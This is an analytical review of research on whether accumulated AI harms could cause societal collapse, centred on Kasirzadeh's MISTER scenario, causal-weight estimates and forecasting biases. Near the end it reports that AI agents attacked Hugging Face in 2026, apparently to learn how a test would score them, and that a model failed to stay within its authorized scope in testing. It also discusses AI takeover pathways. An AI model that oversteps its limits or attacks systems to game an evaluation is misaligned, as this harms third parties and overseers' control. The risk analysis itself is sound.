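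*How long until recovery after collapse?*, a post in a continuing review of research on societal collapse, says that how quickly survivors could rebuild depends on how complex their society was before the collapse, how much they lost and what counts as recovery. It took thousands of years to get from the first farming villages to the first industrial societies. South Korea went from a mainly agricultural economy to an advanced industrial one in about 40 years, with imported machines and foreign customers. Survivors of a global collapse would have fewer advantages than South Korea but more than the first farmers, because they would know what was possible and have examples of the technology to take apart.

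People can also prepare for a collapse. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, a 2026 modelling paper, recovery depends on how much knowledge, technology and resources survive and how long rebuilding takes. People could improve both, for instance with "recovery kits", collections of essential knowledge for rebuilding. In a hypothetical example, a civilization that typically lasted 1,000 years and took 250 to rebuild would be functioning 80% of the time, and halving the rebuilding time would raise that to 89%. This calculation assumes that civilization always recovers eventually, so it can't show whether a collapse could be permanent.

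One such store, the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic, holds more than a million seed samples and has already proved useful. After the Syrian civil war cut researchers off from an important seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew their duplicates from Svalbard in 2015, grew new plants in Lebanon and Morocco, and later returned fresh seeds to the vault. But they were working from countries at peace, with flights and functioning laboratories. After a world war, the seeds would be useful only if somebody could still reach them.

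## Which interactions carry the causal weight

Kasirzadeh writes that the events of the crisis in the MISTER scenario exacerbate one another, but she does not rank them by how much each contributes to the collapse. Choosing between protective measures requires some idea of those contributions. Better network security, for example, might prevent a blackout, while a seed vault would only help people rebuild after a collapse.

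### Removing one harm at a time

A harm's causal weight is how much less likely or less severe the outcome would be without it. One can estimate it by imagining how the crisis would unfold in 2040 with that harm missing and everything else unchanged. If the chance of irreversible collapse is P in the full scenario and P′ without the harm, the weight is (P − P′)/P. A weight of 0 means the harm makes no difference, and a weight of 1 means the collapse cannot happen without it.

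The weights of several harms don't have to add up to 1. If a collapse requires both a long blackout and a paralysed government, removing either one prevents it, so each has a weight of 1. It makes no sense to ask what percentage of such a collapse each harm caused, just as it makes no sense to ask how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

The test can also miss harms that can substitute for each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lasting unrest has a 40% chance where trust is low and a 10% chance where it is high, and that manipulation and surveillance are each enough to make trust low. If only one is removed, the other still keeps trust low and the chance stays at 40%. Each harm therefore gets a weight of zero, although removing both would cut the risk by three-quarters. A complete test would also remove the harms in groups, but for the five MISTER harms that means judging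 32 versions of 2040, and nobody has the evidence to do that. Removing them one at a time is more manageable, as long as one checks for harms that can substitute for each other.

AI may also be responsible for only part of a harm. Americans' trust in their government fell long before anyone could make a deepfake, so preventing AI manipulation would not restore it. The table therefore rates the causal weight of each harm separately from AI's share in producing it. The ratings are rough judgements based on cases such as the Ukrainian grid attacks, the New York blackouts and police use of AI in China. Digital and biological insecurity have separate rows, as do surveillance and lost trust, because the harms in each pair act so differently. Epistemic insecurity has no row because it overlaps with manipulation and lost trust.

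| Harm removed | What changes in the crisis | Weight | AI's share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital insecurity | Nobody attacks the grids, so the crisis needs another trigger | Very high | Large for attacks on many grids at once, small for attacks on one region |
| Engineered pathogens | Nothing | None | Uncertain |
| Manipulation | Fewer people blame one another, and fewer false instructions slow the repairs | Low to moderate | Large for tailored messages and fakes |
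| Lost trust, whatever its source | More people follow emergency instructions | Moderate | Probably small so far |
| Surveillance | People can organize more easily, for protest or for mutual help | Unclear, possibly negative | Large |
| Economic destabilization | The blackout still causes a crash, but households and governments can afford a faster recovery | Moderate | Large for job loss, smaller for market panics |
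| Rights infringement | Courts and journalists expose mistakes sooner | Low at first, higher in a long recovery | Small, since governments can weaken courts without AI |

A harm has negative weight if removing it would make the crisis worse. In China, police AI made protests less likely, so a 2040 scenario without surveillance might have larger riots. It might also have stronger local groups that could calm the unrest. No study has measured which effect would be larger in a blackout.

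Digital insecurity has the highest rating because the crisis begins with a cyberattack, but another event could start it instead. In March 1989 a solar storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. A much larger storm could damage grids on several continents without AI being involved.

The same test gives a different picture when applied to the six links. Link 4 matters little because many of the AI systems that malfunction in it would have no electricity anyway. Repairs would go faster without the riots of Link 3, but long outages do not always lead to riots, since Puerto Rico held together through months without a grid. Link 5 matters most for the ending. Without war, the continents that still had power could send engineers, transformers and food to the others, which would then have a way to recover.

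MISTER does not include war, however. Earlier in the paper, Kasirzadeh treats the military as one of the world's three main subsystems, along with the economy and politics, and mentions possible feedback between military AI and international rivalry, but she leaves this out of the background conditions of 2040. War, the step that does most to make the collapse irreversible, therefore has no accumulated AI harm assigned to it.

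### What the crisis takes from the background

Kasirzadeh sets the crisis "against this background condition", so every harm she has described is present when the grids fail. But her account of the crisis, under 400 words long, uses only some of them.

The escalating cyberattacks lead to Link 1. Years of deepfakes and disinformation feed the unrest in Link 3. For Link 4 she introduces two new conditions, small errors in AI systems and "regulatory upheaval". Surveillance and rights infringement drive none of the links.

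Several of the most striking details of 2040 play no part in the collapse. Nobody releases an engineered pathogen, though a pandemic in cities without working hospitals would be among the deadliest interactions the story could include. The loss of nearly 40% of jobs, the failure of basic income and the concentration of wealth are not mentioned again, and neither are the rival digital blocs. The blocs would be an obvious reason for the failure of global coordination in Link 5, but Kasirzadeh attributes it to internal crises and broken infrastructure.

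The description of the markets in Link 2 as "already destabilized by AI-induced manipulations" seems out of place. In the economic background, they are unstable because fast trading programs amplify one another's moves, and the manipulation she describes elsewhere concerns propaganda and personal beliefs.

The paper's history probably explains the mismatch. The 2024 draft was set in 2035, and its economic background concerned deceptive financial products, so a reference to manipulated markets made sense. The final version is set in 2040 and has a new economic background of mass unemployment, but its description of the crisis is almost word for word the same.

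The author in effect ran a removal test herself when she replaced one economic harm with another and the six links stayed the same. The story as written therefore needs only a fragile economy, whether the fragility comes from deceptive products, unemployment or something else. A reader might find the crisis equally convincing after either background, which is a reason to be wary of feeling that the details explain it.

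The comparison does not show that mass unemployment would be harmless in a real blackout, or that Kasirzadeh considers it unimportant. She may have updated the background because job loss had become a more pressing concern, and regarded the crisis as an outline that did not need to mention everything.

She could also reply that the accumulative hypothesis depends only on how much the harms weaken society in total, not on which harms build up. That position is coherent, but it would make the scenario much less useful for deciding which harm to reduce first. It also needs a common measure of how much each harm weakens society, which nobody has.

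### How much does the trigger do by itself?

Kasirzadeh writes in the paper's introduction that once systems are fragile enough, "a modest perturbation could trigger cascading failures". If so, the fragility would carry nearly all the causal weight and the trigger very little, since some modest disturbance always comes along.

Much of the harm in the MISTER scenario comes from its trigger, an attack that causes a huge blackout. A blackout on that scale would be one of the worst disasters in history even in a world with full employment, honest media and strong courts. Without the attack, the world of 2040 would be unequal, frightened and closely watched, but it would still function. The scenario would illustrate the accumulative hypothesis better if a small trigger, such as a one-day outage, brought down a society that would once have coped with it.

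New York allows roughly this comparison because it had three large blackouts under different conditions. Looting and arson were negligible in 1965 but accounted for almost half of the cost in 1977, when the city was under severe strain. If that strain explains all of the disorder, the background had a weight of almost 0.5 for the cost of the 1977 blackout. That is probably an upper limit, since the late hour also helped the looters and some looting happens in calmer cities. The weight was zero for the outcome that concerns Kasirzadeh, because New York recovered.

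This is only one city, and its grid was back within about a day. But it suggests that strains in a society can roughly double the damage from a shock without bringing it anywhere near collapse. To cause an irreversible collapse, the strains would have to become much more powerful as the outage grew longer or larger. Coupled networks behave this way, but it is still a hypothesis that societies do.

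### Do the harms that block recovery matter most?

Harms can contribute to a collapse by starting it, spreading it, or preventing people from recovering. In MISTER, digital insecurity starts the crisis, and fragile markets and divisive propaganda help spread it. Distrust, poverty and weak courts would mainly delay recovery. A single harm can play more than one of these roles. False stories could incite a riot on the first night of a blackout and, a month later, persuade a town to refuse a repair crew.

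The harms that block recovery arguably matter most. Many events can start a crisis, so preventing one leaves the rest, whereas a society that recovers well is safer from all of them. Suppose ten kinds of event are equally likely to cause a global breakdown, and people fail to recover from one breakdown in ten. Eliminating one kind of event would reduce the risk of permanent collapse by a tenth, while halving the share of breakdowns that become permanent would reduce it by half.

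Past and modeled disasters partly support this. In the Lloyd's blackout scenarios, the cost grows roughly in proportion to the days without power. China's famine lasted longer because nobody could challenge the false harvest figures. In both cases, whatever delayed the remedy greatly increased the harm.

But no case shows distrust, poverty or lost rights permanently preventing a society's recovery, rather than delaying it. China's famine ended, New York recovered, and countries where few people trust the government still repair their power lines. Other causes could block recovery permanently, such as nuclear war, lost industrial skills, exhausted resources and systems that cannot restart without one another. Of these, only lost skills and mutual dependence have much connection with the harms of 2040, because automation could produce both.

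The ranking therefore depends on the outcome. If the outcome is the number of deaths in the first year, the size of the blackout and the grid's repair time probably matter most. If it is the permanent loss of civilization, the harms that block recovery matter most, but none of those in the MISTER acronym seems strong enough to cause it alone. They might be strong enough together, since no society on record has faced all of them during a worldwide breakdown. Someone who believes this would still have to explain how obstacles that each delay recovery could together prevent it.

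AI could make the largest difference at the start of a collapse, because attacking many grids at once takes more skilled labour than any known group has, and AI could supply it. AI could also contribute substantially to spreading the crisis, through personalised persuasion and job loss. It has much less to do with the obstacles that could make a collapse permanent, such as nuclear arsenals and depleted coal seams, which long predate modern AI. The main exceptions are that people might forget industrial skills once machines do the work, and that AI might influence a decision to use nuclear weapons.

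The causal weights would also change if the outcome were a permanent dictatorship instead of a collapse. Surveillance, whose effect in the blackout scenario is unclear, would be central, and AI would play a large part in it.

### Accounts in which rivalry between states matters most

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connected the everyday harms of AI to existential catastrophe before Kasirzadeh did. Their 2022 paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, includes a diagram of the causal paths between the two. They use Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example.

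Present and near-future AI is on the left of the diagram. Arrows run from it to cybersecurity, social media, and the power relations between states, between states and corporations, and between states and citizens. Further arrows lead to six sources of existential risk: nuclear weapons, biological threats, environmental damage, natural disasters, a misaligned general AI, and a stable repressive regime. Two general factors lie in between: the diversion of attention and money from other dangers, and political systems that can no longer make good decisions.

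Counting the arrows gives a crude measure of causal weight. Relations between states affect five of the six sources of risk, because an AI arms race could divert resources and encourage careless development, and a great-power war could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Surveillance affects only one source, the repressive regime. Cybersecurity affects none directly and matters only because it can worsen relations between states.

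This nearly reverses the emphasis of MISTER, in which a cyberattack causes the catastrophe through blackouts and war appears late. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their reading of the diagram speculative because the arrows don't show the size of an effect, so five weak arrows could matter less than one strong one. As they describe it, the diagram also has no loops. Their text describes a vicious circle, in which polarization helps misinformation spread and propagandists then exploit the polarization, but all of it happens inside the box for social media.

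Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, gives a more recent account that ends in war. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), he sorts the ways AI could turn out very badly into five overlapping families. In one, which he calls a "hot mess", many small harms add up to disaster without any single cause. He guesses that if the arrival of AI as capable as people goes badly, it will go badly in this way. He compares it to the First World War, which arose from long-standing tensions and one immediate trigger, though no party intended a four-year global conflict.

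His outline of how it might happen runs as follows:

1. Many people lose their jobs and blame AI. Public hostility slows the building of data centres, so computing power becomes scarce.
2. Companies reserve what they have for their most profitable customers, which widens inequality.
3. Terrorists use AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models.
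4. Only the AI companies themselves and the security services now use the best systems, and rumours spread about what these can do.
5. China stops releasing its models openly and begins a secret programme of its own. The two countries race in fear of each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the hydrogen bomb.
6. One side comes to believe that it has a large but temporary advantage, and strikes first.

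The trigger here is modest, so in this respect the outline fits the accumulative hypothesis better than MISTER does. Under the removal test, the government might still panic after the attack if there were no job losses. Without the attack, it might still take the best systems for itself, because Barak also describes it as worried that commercial use will consume computing power it needs. But if each country could see what the other was building, each would have less reason to fear it. Secrecy and rivalry are the most important causes, and the social harms mainly make the government more likely to choose secrecy.

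In the outline, the government restricts new models as a balancing response, but the restriction becomes a link in the chain. Barak argues that measures against one danger can increase another. Restricting advanced AI to a few trusted users may prevent misuse while concentrating power, and distributing it widely has the opposite effects. The removal test leaves out such side effects because it assumes that one harm disappears and everything else stays the same, which no real policy can achieve. For example, a government that monitored everyone's computers to reduce the threat of cyberattacks would add to another MISTER harm. A harm's causal weight is therefore the most that a policy against it could gain if it had no side effects, good or bad.

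Rivalry between companies could work in a similar way. A company racing its competitors may spend less on security, which could let criminals steal one of its models. It may also mistake gains in capability for gains in safety, which speeds up the race. The race does not harm the public directly, but it makes misuse, accidents and loss of control more likely. MISTER has no category for this kind of cause, because each of its letters stands for a harm that people suffer directly.

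Some writers on gradual or catastrophic harm do not rely on interactions between harms. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* concerns risk that builds up through the repetition, order, persistence or feedback of one person's exchanges with AI. Many small instances of the same harm could accumulate this way without any other harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces separate paths from hazard to damage for six dangers, including cyberattacks and geopolitical conflict. Chin classifies the danger from biological and similar weapons as linear and first-order, leading directly from misuse to mass casualties. Engineered pathogens may be so easy to leave out of Kasirzadeh's crisis because they can be catastrophic without the other harms. Chin also notes that second-order effects, such as political instability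 caused by mass unemployment, receive much less attention.

### Attempts to measure the interactions

The largest recent expert survey on the subject rated AI risks separately. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organizations and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, five remained above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, the concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment.

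In this survey, "catastrophic" means any harm that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion, a much lower threshold than in Kasirzadeh's paper. The mildest version of the Lloyd's blackout, which costs the US economy $243 billion, would qualify. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the percentages summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

The experts rated competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and states to release AI before it is safe, as severe as dangerous capabilities. Both scored 3.49 on a five-point scale, the highest of any risk. Competition causes catastrophe mostly by leading to other harms, so the experts appear to have given a high rating to a cause that depends on interactions.

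The probability of each harm does not show how likely the harms are to occur together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the chance of five or more would be only about 3%. If a common cause triggered either all 18 or none, the chance of any catastrophe would be 10%, and all 18 would occur together. Only the second case resembles a perfect storm, but the experts' estimates for each risk are compatible with both.

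Measuring the connections is harder partly because there are so many. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) borrows a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors take two aspects of an AI system at a time, such as its capabilities and its knowledge of a field, and judge whether the pair opens new paths to harm, amplifies existing ones or changes their nature. Combinations of three or more are too numerous to examine in full, so the guide recommends working from a catalogue of known and imagined threats. The 24 risks in the Delphi study would make 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. A scenario such as MISTER can be a useful entry in that kind of catalogue, since it picks out one combination for closer study.

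*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses scenarios and a graphical notation called Agentology to explore dangers that emerge when many AI agents communicate. These interactions between machines could matter for Link 1's botnets or for trading programs, but they do not include, for example, the effect of unemployment on trust. The researchers describe their field as just beginning.

A simulation could in principle perform the removal test directly. In an agent-based model, many simulated people follow rules and react to one another, and researchers can run the same crisis repeatedly with one harm switched off. Epidemiologists use such models to estimate the effects of closing schools, for example. Early in 2025, *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) reported no known agent-based model of the harms of generative AI. The paper also noted that a simulation can show what goes wrong, but researchers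 usually test only the remedies they already had in mind. This weakness applies to any use of the method for MISTER.

Climate research offers a less speculative method. In 2021, Catherine Richards, Richard Lupton and Julian Allwood published a diagram of how climate change could lead to societal collapse through food shortages. Because no modern global society has collapsed, they used conditions that earlier writers associate with collapse, such as famine, conflict and mass migration, as stand-ins. They then searched for studies with data on each connection and drew an arrow only where they found some. An arrow's colour represents the kind of method those studies used, and its thickness represents how many studies support it, so readers can see where the evidence is thin.

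A diagram like this for MISTER would have solid arrows from economic crisis to unrest and from unrest to government repression. The arrow from AI persuasion to lasting distrust would be faint, if it appeared at all, because the measured effects mostly fade within months. Thickness in such a diagram shows how much attention a connection has received, not how strong it is. The arrow from unrest to foreign war would therefore be thick, because researchers have tested that connection many times, although their results conflict.

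Experts could estimate the strength of each interaction through a cross-impact study, a method that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s. Each expert estimates the probability of every event, then how each probability would change if one of the other events had happened. The five MISTER harms would need only 20 questions about how one harm changes the probability of another, so the panel that rated 24 risks could have answered them in one round. The closest existing surveys ask which risks go together. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey, respondents judged inequality the most interconnected risk, but that does not establish what inequality causes.

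Kasirzadeh proposes testing the accumulative hypothesis with system dynamics, a kind of simulation that tracks stocks, such as trust or savings, and the flows that raise or lower them. She notes that this is difficult because the feedbacks change as a crisis develops, and because researchers would have to validate the model against history and controlled experiments. Validation is the more serious difficulty, because a small error in the estimated strength of a strong feedback loop could change whether the model predicts collapse. Researchers could still run the model across the whole range of plausible strengths. A harm whose removal prevented collapse in nearly all the runs would deserve priority even if nobody knew the true values.

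## How likely the whole scenario is and what it leaves unspecified

Neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales estimates how likely a collapse is. Kasirzadeh aims to explain causes and leaves probabilities to separate research. Readers of the MISTER scenario will still form an impression of its likelihood, and one common error can make that impression too high while another can make it too low.

### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

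By the conjunction rule of probability, adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable. For example, a cyberattack that blacks out three continents cannot be likelier than a blackout of three continents from any cause, because the second includes the first. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people, including professional forecasters, often break this rule.

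In July 1982 the two psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people, giving it a 2.2% chance of happening somewhere in North America but a 3.1% chance of happening because of an earthquake in California.

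The invasion and the earthquake raised the estimates because each supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of both occurring. Every link in MISTER supplies a cause for a later one, so readers may make the same mistake. A reader who thinks that riots would surely follow such a blackout has judged the chance of riots given the blackout, but not how likely the blackout is.

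Tversky and Kahneman accept that a scenario can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, which is how Kasirzadeh uses hers. They object to using scenarios as the main way of judging probability.

They also describe a bias that could make people underestimate danger. People tend to overrate the chance of an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. The collapse of a well-run society resembles the failure of a careful plan, so a reader could overestimate the chance of MISTER while underestimating the chance that civilization collapses in some other way.

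### Counting possible versions of 2040

Counting cases makes the conjunction rule easier to see. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be larger than the first, but 65% of the students gave a larger one. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% made this error. But in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), a reply to their critic, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky argued that judgments of frequency are also open to large biases.

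The table below applies the method to MISTER. It starts with 10,000 possible versions of the years up to 2040 and shows how many are left after each link. All the probabilities are invented.

| Link | Each link judged alone | Given the earlier links | Given the earlier links, in a healthier society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A cyberattack blacks out three continents | 0.2, leaving 2,000 | 0.2, leaving 2,000 | 0.2, leaving 2,000 |
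| 2. Economies and markets crash | 0.5, leaving 1,000 | 0.8, leaving 1,600 | 0.8, leaving 1,600 |
| 3. Unrest spreads and lasts | 0.5, leaving 500 | 0.8, leaving 1,280 | 0.4, leaving 640 |
| 4. AI failures spread through essential services | 0.5, leaving 250 | 0.8, leaving 1,024 | 0.5, leaving 320 |
| 5. Coordination fails and large wars follow | 0.2, leaving 50 | 0.5, leaving 512 | 0.3, leaving 96 |
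| 6. People never recover | 0.1, leaving 5 | 0.3, leaving 154 | 0.2, leaving 19 |
| Chance of the whole scenario | 0.05% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Judging each link in isolation gives the whole scenario a probability of 0.05%, but this treats a blackout of three continents as if it had no effect on the economy. Letting each step make the next ones more likely gives 1.5%, about thirty times as much. The difference reflects the claim that the events of the crisis make one another worse.

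Only part of the increase from 5 to 154 supports the accumulative hypothesis, because a long blackout would crash any economy, with or without years of accumulated AI harm. The last column is for the same attack on a society with high trust, full employment and strong courts, where 19 versions end in permanent collapse. With these numbers, the ordinary consequences of a disaster raise the count from 5 to 19, and the accumulated harms raise it from 19 to 154.

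The accumulative hypothesis is about this last, eightfold increase, which nobody has measured. The closest evidence is from New York, where the strains of 1977 may have doubled the cost of a one-day blackout. If the increase were twofold instead of eightfold, 38 versions would remain instead of 154.

The table also shows that the probability depends heavily on how the scenario ends. With the same numbers, 512 versions reach large wars, so the weaker hypothesis, in which the catastrophe is not existential, would have a probability of 5%.

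### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying many probabilities can also mislead. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each gives a total of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise does not prove a forecast wrong, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, used this case as an example of what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his account of it. People who commit the fallacy make some of these mistakes:

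- They use the probability of each stage on its own instead of its probability given that all the earlier stages have happened. Even people who know the rule find it hard to change their minds enough when they only imagine the earlier stages.
- They treat every stage as necessary when there are other ways to reach the outcome.
- They give most stages a middling probability, so a longer list of stages always produces a smaller answer. A sceptic can exploit this by adding stages.

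All of these could happen with MISTER. If attackers really had blacked out three continents, people would also know that AI had become far better at hacking than defenders expected, and that companies and governments had missed the attackers' preparations at hundreds of sites. Both would be reasons to expect more failures elsewhere. Someone who imagines the blackout but keeps today's view of governments and AI will underestimate the probabilities of the later steps.

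The number of stages is also arbitrary. For Link 1, an attacker would have to break into the grids, stay hidden, start a cascade in each one and prevent a restart. Someone who gave each step a 50% chance would put the link at 6%, not the 20% in the table. To reach 20%, each step would need a probability of about 67%. Splitting a link doesn't distort the result if the estimates are right, but people seldom adjust their estimates for the number of steps.

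Some links may also be unnecessary. Many of the AI systems in Link 4 would have no power anyway, so the crisis could probably continue without their failures. If the wars and the permanent collapse were just as likely without Link 4, removing it would raise the total probability from 1.5% to 1.9%.

jefftk defends estimates made in stages. Yudkowsky had criticized his estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. He replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages, and that he knew of only one main route to success. He admits that his first attempt had so many categories for unexpected problems that together they implied a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. In his view, breaking a problem into stages makes people think through the steps. It also works well for businesses that estimate how many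 people will go through each step towards a purchase.

He is right that multiplying the probabilities is sound when they are conditional and every stage is necessary. But no one can correct the estimates for MISTER the way a business corrects its own, by counting customers at each step, because nobody has seen a blackout of three continents.

### One route among many

Even a correct estimate of MISTER's probability would cover only one route to collapse, not the accumulative hypothesis as a whole. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that pathway, but that judging the overall risk also requires looking at alternative routes and shared weaknesses. A solar storm, a fault in widely used software or a war could start a similar crisis. The probability of collapse by any route is at least as high as the probability of MISTER.

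The EA Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses how a long list of routes can make a disaster look too likely, just as a long list of stages can make it look impossible. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total of almost 10%. But someone who writes "1%" to mean "very unlikely" might just as easily have written "0.1%", which would give a total of about 1%, because people can hardly feel the difference between such small numbers.

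The routes are also linked, because each leads to permanent collapse only if people fail to recover. Evidence about recovery would therefore improve the estimates for all of them, while evidence about cyberattacks would improve only some.

### What the authors claim about plausibility

Kasirzadeh concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. This is a reason not to dismiss gradual catastrophes merely because they are gradual, but it does not show that the two hypotheses are equally probable.

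The weakest step in the decisive hypothesis is its reliance on a machine that does not yet exist, one able to overpower humanity and with a reason to do so. Such a machine could make the catastrophe permanent by killing everyone or keeping survivors from rebuilding. The accumulative hypothesis needs no such machine, and many of the harms it starts from already exist, but it has more trouble explaining why the collapse would be permanent. Nobody in MISTER is trying to keep civilization from recovering, so something else has to explain why it never does. Her claim is therefore more convincing for catastrophes that people recover from than for existential ones.

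Bales says he has not shown that a polycrisis is more likely than not, and he does not claim to have established that anyone should act to prevent one. He argues only that it is plausible enough to deserve further study, given how much is at stake. His argument meets this low standard, since each harm he describes already exists in some form and the study would take few resources compared with the possible loss.

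The standard is so low that many other dangers would meet it too, so a government cannot use it to decide which of them to spend money on. NASA's engineers, whose failure models he takes as his example, can compare possible failures because they test valves and seals until they break and have records from earlier flights.

Bales also writes that his work and Kasirzadeh's strengthen the case for taking such scenarios seriously, because they draw on different mechanisms and evidence. Together they do make the general idea harder to dismiss, but neither author has measured how strongly one AI harm affects another, so their agreement is weak evidence about the size of the danger.

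### What the scenarios leave out

| Missing detail | Kasirzadeh | Bales |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks, and why | Not stated or discussed | Not needed, since he describes no particular attack |
| How long the blackout lasts | Not stated or discussed | Not needed |
| How strongly each harm affects the others | Not stated; she asks for new methods to calculate it | Not stated, beyond "much worse" |
| How quickly each step follows the last | No durations for the crisis; she says the timing of the build-up is uncertain | Not stated |
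| The level of harm at which recovery fails | Assumed to exist; she leaves its value to other research | Not proposed |
| Balancing responses | A basic income that fails; she says it is uncertain how different feedbacks interact | Deliberately set aside |
| Defensive uses of AI | Not discussed | Deliberately set aside |

Kasirzadeh therefore admits the gaps in her general theory but not those in the story, such as who the attacker is. She calls the attack "AI-driven" and "orchestrated", which could describe a government using AI, a criminal gang or a botnet acting without orders. Criminals would probably want money and have a reason to stop once paid. A government might keep attacking during the repairs. A botnet might have no demands, and the victims would have nobody to negotiate with.

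The rivalry between the two blocs in her 2040 background could be a motive for the attack, though she does not use it. The United States today has allies in Europe, Asia and Australia, so an attack on three continents could target its bloc alone. That would be an act of war, and the wars of Link 5 might begin on the first day instead of growing out of economic and social breakdown.

The speed of events matters because people make repairs while the crisis spreads. Suppose that in nine out of ten of the table's 2,000 blackouts, power returned within a week and no large war followed. At most 200 versions could then reach Link 5, instead of 512. If 30% of those never recovered, at most 60 would end in permanent collapse, instead of 154. Readers can't make this correction if a scenario doesn't say how long its events take.

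Kasirzadeh suggests setting thresholds from risk assessments, historical trends and expert opinion, and updating them as conditions change, but she says that working out their values is beyond the scope of her paper. Without those values, no observation could count against the hypothesis. If a country survived a severe shock, a supporter of the hypothesis could always say that the country had not yet reached its threshold.

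Both accounts leave out balancing responses and defensive AI, which makes them more alarming than a forecast should be. Bales accepts that a full evaluation would have to cover whether AI's benefits would prevent the harms. Because the links' probabilities are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total. If AI-assisted defence cut the chance of the attack in Link 1 from 20% to 10%, the chance of the whole scenario would fall from 1.5% to 0.8%, even if nothing else improved.

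### Bales's assumptions and the events of 2026

In his model, Bales assumes three things about the coming decades without arguing for them, and asks what could follow if they hold. Estimating the overall probability of a polycrisis therefore also requires judging how likely the assumptions are.

*No single actor dominates the world.* Bales assumes that many people, governments and companies continue to share power and that none can ignore the united opposition of the rest. This still held in 2026. On the index that the firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points in late September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 earlier that month. SiliconANGLE reported that the Chinese company Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which anyone can download, scored 46.3. The United States and China also agreed that month to hold talks on AI, which neither would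 need if it already dominated.

Bales also assumes that humans remain in charge of this shared power, and that condition is changing faster. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

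Bales expects harm from people's failure to adapt, but assumes that change is slow enough for them to follow events, if necessary with the help of AI tools. In May 2026 METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, said that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were no longer hard enough. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, but according to the company's report, it did not find out until 20 July that they were probably responsible. Meanwhile, the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

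People did react, however. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. MISTER leaves out balancing responses like these. Humans could still follow what was happening in 2026, but often only afterward.

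Bales assumes there are no AI agents with unlimited ambitions, like the paperclip maximizer, and none that pursue harmless goals by radically unexpected means. The first part of this assumption has held, since nobody has reported an agent trying to gain unlimited resources. The second part looks doubtful. According to METR, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a test would score them. Few people would have expected them to attack another company to achieve such a limited goal.

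The danger remains if this assumption fails, because agents that attack real targets for trivial reasons would make Link 1 possible without any human enemy. The assumption also covers only the starting point of Bales's model, in which an AI takeover is one possible result of a polycrisis. Without it, the danger of a takeover could be present from the beginning.

The assumptions also depend on one another, so multiplying three separate estimates would repeat the multiple-stage fallacy. Very rapid progress, for example, would make it easier for one company or country to get far ahead. Bales notes that even if the assumptions held only briefly, getting through that period safely could still be important.

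### Is the model too complex to be useful?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable. If nobody can track how small disruptions add up, the model is of little use for assessing or reducing risk.

She replies that the complexity is an advantage because AI does affect society through many connected systems. She writes that the paperclip story, though simple and elegant, leaves these connections out. A model that includes them can help people decide what to monitor, such as how harms compound, critical thresholds and early signs of instability. She proposes using system dynamics simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

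*Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues arguments about AI risk, including a related one against the decisive hypothesis. According to this argument, complex systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do without letting them run, so simple stories about extinction are implausible. This supports Kasirzadeh's case against the paperclip story, but it also counts against MISTER, which predicts a particular chain of six links in a very complicated world.

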